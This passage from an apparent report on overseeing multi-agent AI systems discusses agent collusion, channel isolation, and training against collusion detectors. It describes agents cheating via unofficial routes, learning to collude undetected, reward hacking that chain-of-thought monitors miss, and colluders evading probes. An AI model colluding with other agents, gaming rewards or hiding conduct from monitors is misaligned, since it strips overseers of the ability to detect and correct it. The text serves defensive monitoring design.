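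Isolating agents is most dangerous when people wrongly think it works. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents in both incidents, so it had no official conversation to monitor. This supports DeepMind's advice to keep some channels open, but it equally supports building better barriers and setting an alarm for any attempt to write outside them. Even perfect barriers would not stop tacit collusion, which needs no messages.

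DeepMind's study had no isolated group for comparison, so it cannot settle whether an official channel makes agents less likely to use unofficial ones. An experiment could give some groups an official monitored channel and others none. Half the groups of each kind would also have an unofficial route, such as write access to shared storage that should be read-only. If DeepMind's researchers are right, groups with an official channel will be less likely to use the unofficial route. OpenAI's account of its own training suggests the opposite is possible, because agents that learn to collaborate through an approved tool may look for other ways to do it.

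Suppose 40 of 200 groups without an official channel use the unofficial route to cheat, compared with 20 of 200 groups that have one. That would be good evidence that an official channel reduces use of the unofficial route. But if cheating spread through the official channel in another 30 groups, 50 of the groups with an official channel would have cheated, compared with 40 of those without. The researchers would have to count the harm from every route, as well as how much useful work each arrangement produced. They should include some impossible tasks, since many of the Hugging Face agents had no honest way to succeed.

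Until somebody runs such an experiment, the owner can decide job by job. The reviewing agent can reach its first verdict alone and discuss it afterwards on a channel the engineer can read. Teams working for different customers don't need to communicate.

### Training against a detector

The developer may also want to retrain the agents, penalising them whenever a detector flags collusion. But an agent can avoid the penalty either by no longer colluding or by colluding in a way the detector misses, and training reinforces both. Idowu and colleagues expect agents to adapt, for example by adding random variation to their actions or by changing their pattern from time to time.

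Suppose the billing team colludes in 100 of 1,000 practice jobs, each time leaving refunds broken, and a detector flags 90 of them. After retraining, it flags only 9. The developer cannot tell from this number whether collusion has nearly stopped or merely become harder to see. She can find out more with a held-out detector, one that played no part in the training, and with an outcome audit, in which the engineer tests refunds directly in a random 200 jobs. Ignoring false alarms, the expected results are:

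| | Before retraining | After, if collusion has mostly stopped | After, if it is mostly hidden |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Jobs with collusion | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Flags from the detector used in training | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| Flags from a held-out detector that catches 70% | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Broken refunds in the audit | 20 | 2 | 18 |

The held-out detector helps only if it catches the new form of collusion. If the training detector read messages, a probe or a comparison of the agents' actions would probably be a better choice than another model reading the same messages. The developer also has to avoid using the held-out detector to choose among training runs. If she trains 20 versions and keeps the one with the fewest flags, she may select the version that is best at escaping the detector.

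An outcome audit is harder to fool because it measures the owner's loss directly. But it misses harm nobody thought to test for and misconduct that has not yet done damage. An audit of refunds, for example, would not reveal that the agents had broken the accountant's import.

Experiments on single models give reasons for caution about monitors that read a model's written reasoning. According to *Breaking Bad*, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that such monitors can catch reward hacking, but Chen and colleagues found that year that the reasoning is not always faithful. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models on rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour. The trained models then hacked their rewards at least 59% of the time on coding tasks and at least 93% on two other kinds of task, compared with an average of 5% for control models. A monitor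 reading the trained models' reasoning mostly failed to notice the hacking. Its best score for any model and task was 0.34, where 1 is perfect, and it did only slightly better than a much weaker monitor.

This evidence about retraining is indirect, because the experiment studied a faulty reward, not a penalty for being flagged. But it shows that training can produce widespread misconduct that a monitor of the agents' reasoning rarely detects, so a fall in flags is weak evidence that agents have improved. Mohsin and Rahman's colluders evaded a probe more often when told to, without any training. Neither experiment measured what happens when a team trains for many rounds against a collusion detector.

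*Institutional AI* proposes something close to that, fine-tuning agents on the penalties and recoveries that its enforced rules produce. If the rules accepted a 77 to 23 split, training could teach firms to aim for it. Before trying this, the developer should check how the trained agents affect customer prices, which neither the detector nor the ratings measured.

A safer approach for the billing team is to penalise the harm itself where possible. If the score counts a skipped test as a failure and deducts points for broken refunds, the agents gain less from colluding, and they cannot recover those points by wording their messages more carefully. The developer can then keep the detectors out of training and use them to check whether the change worked.
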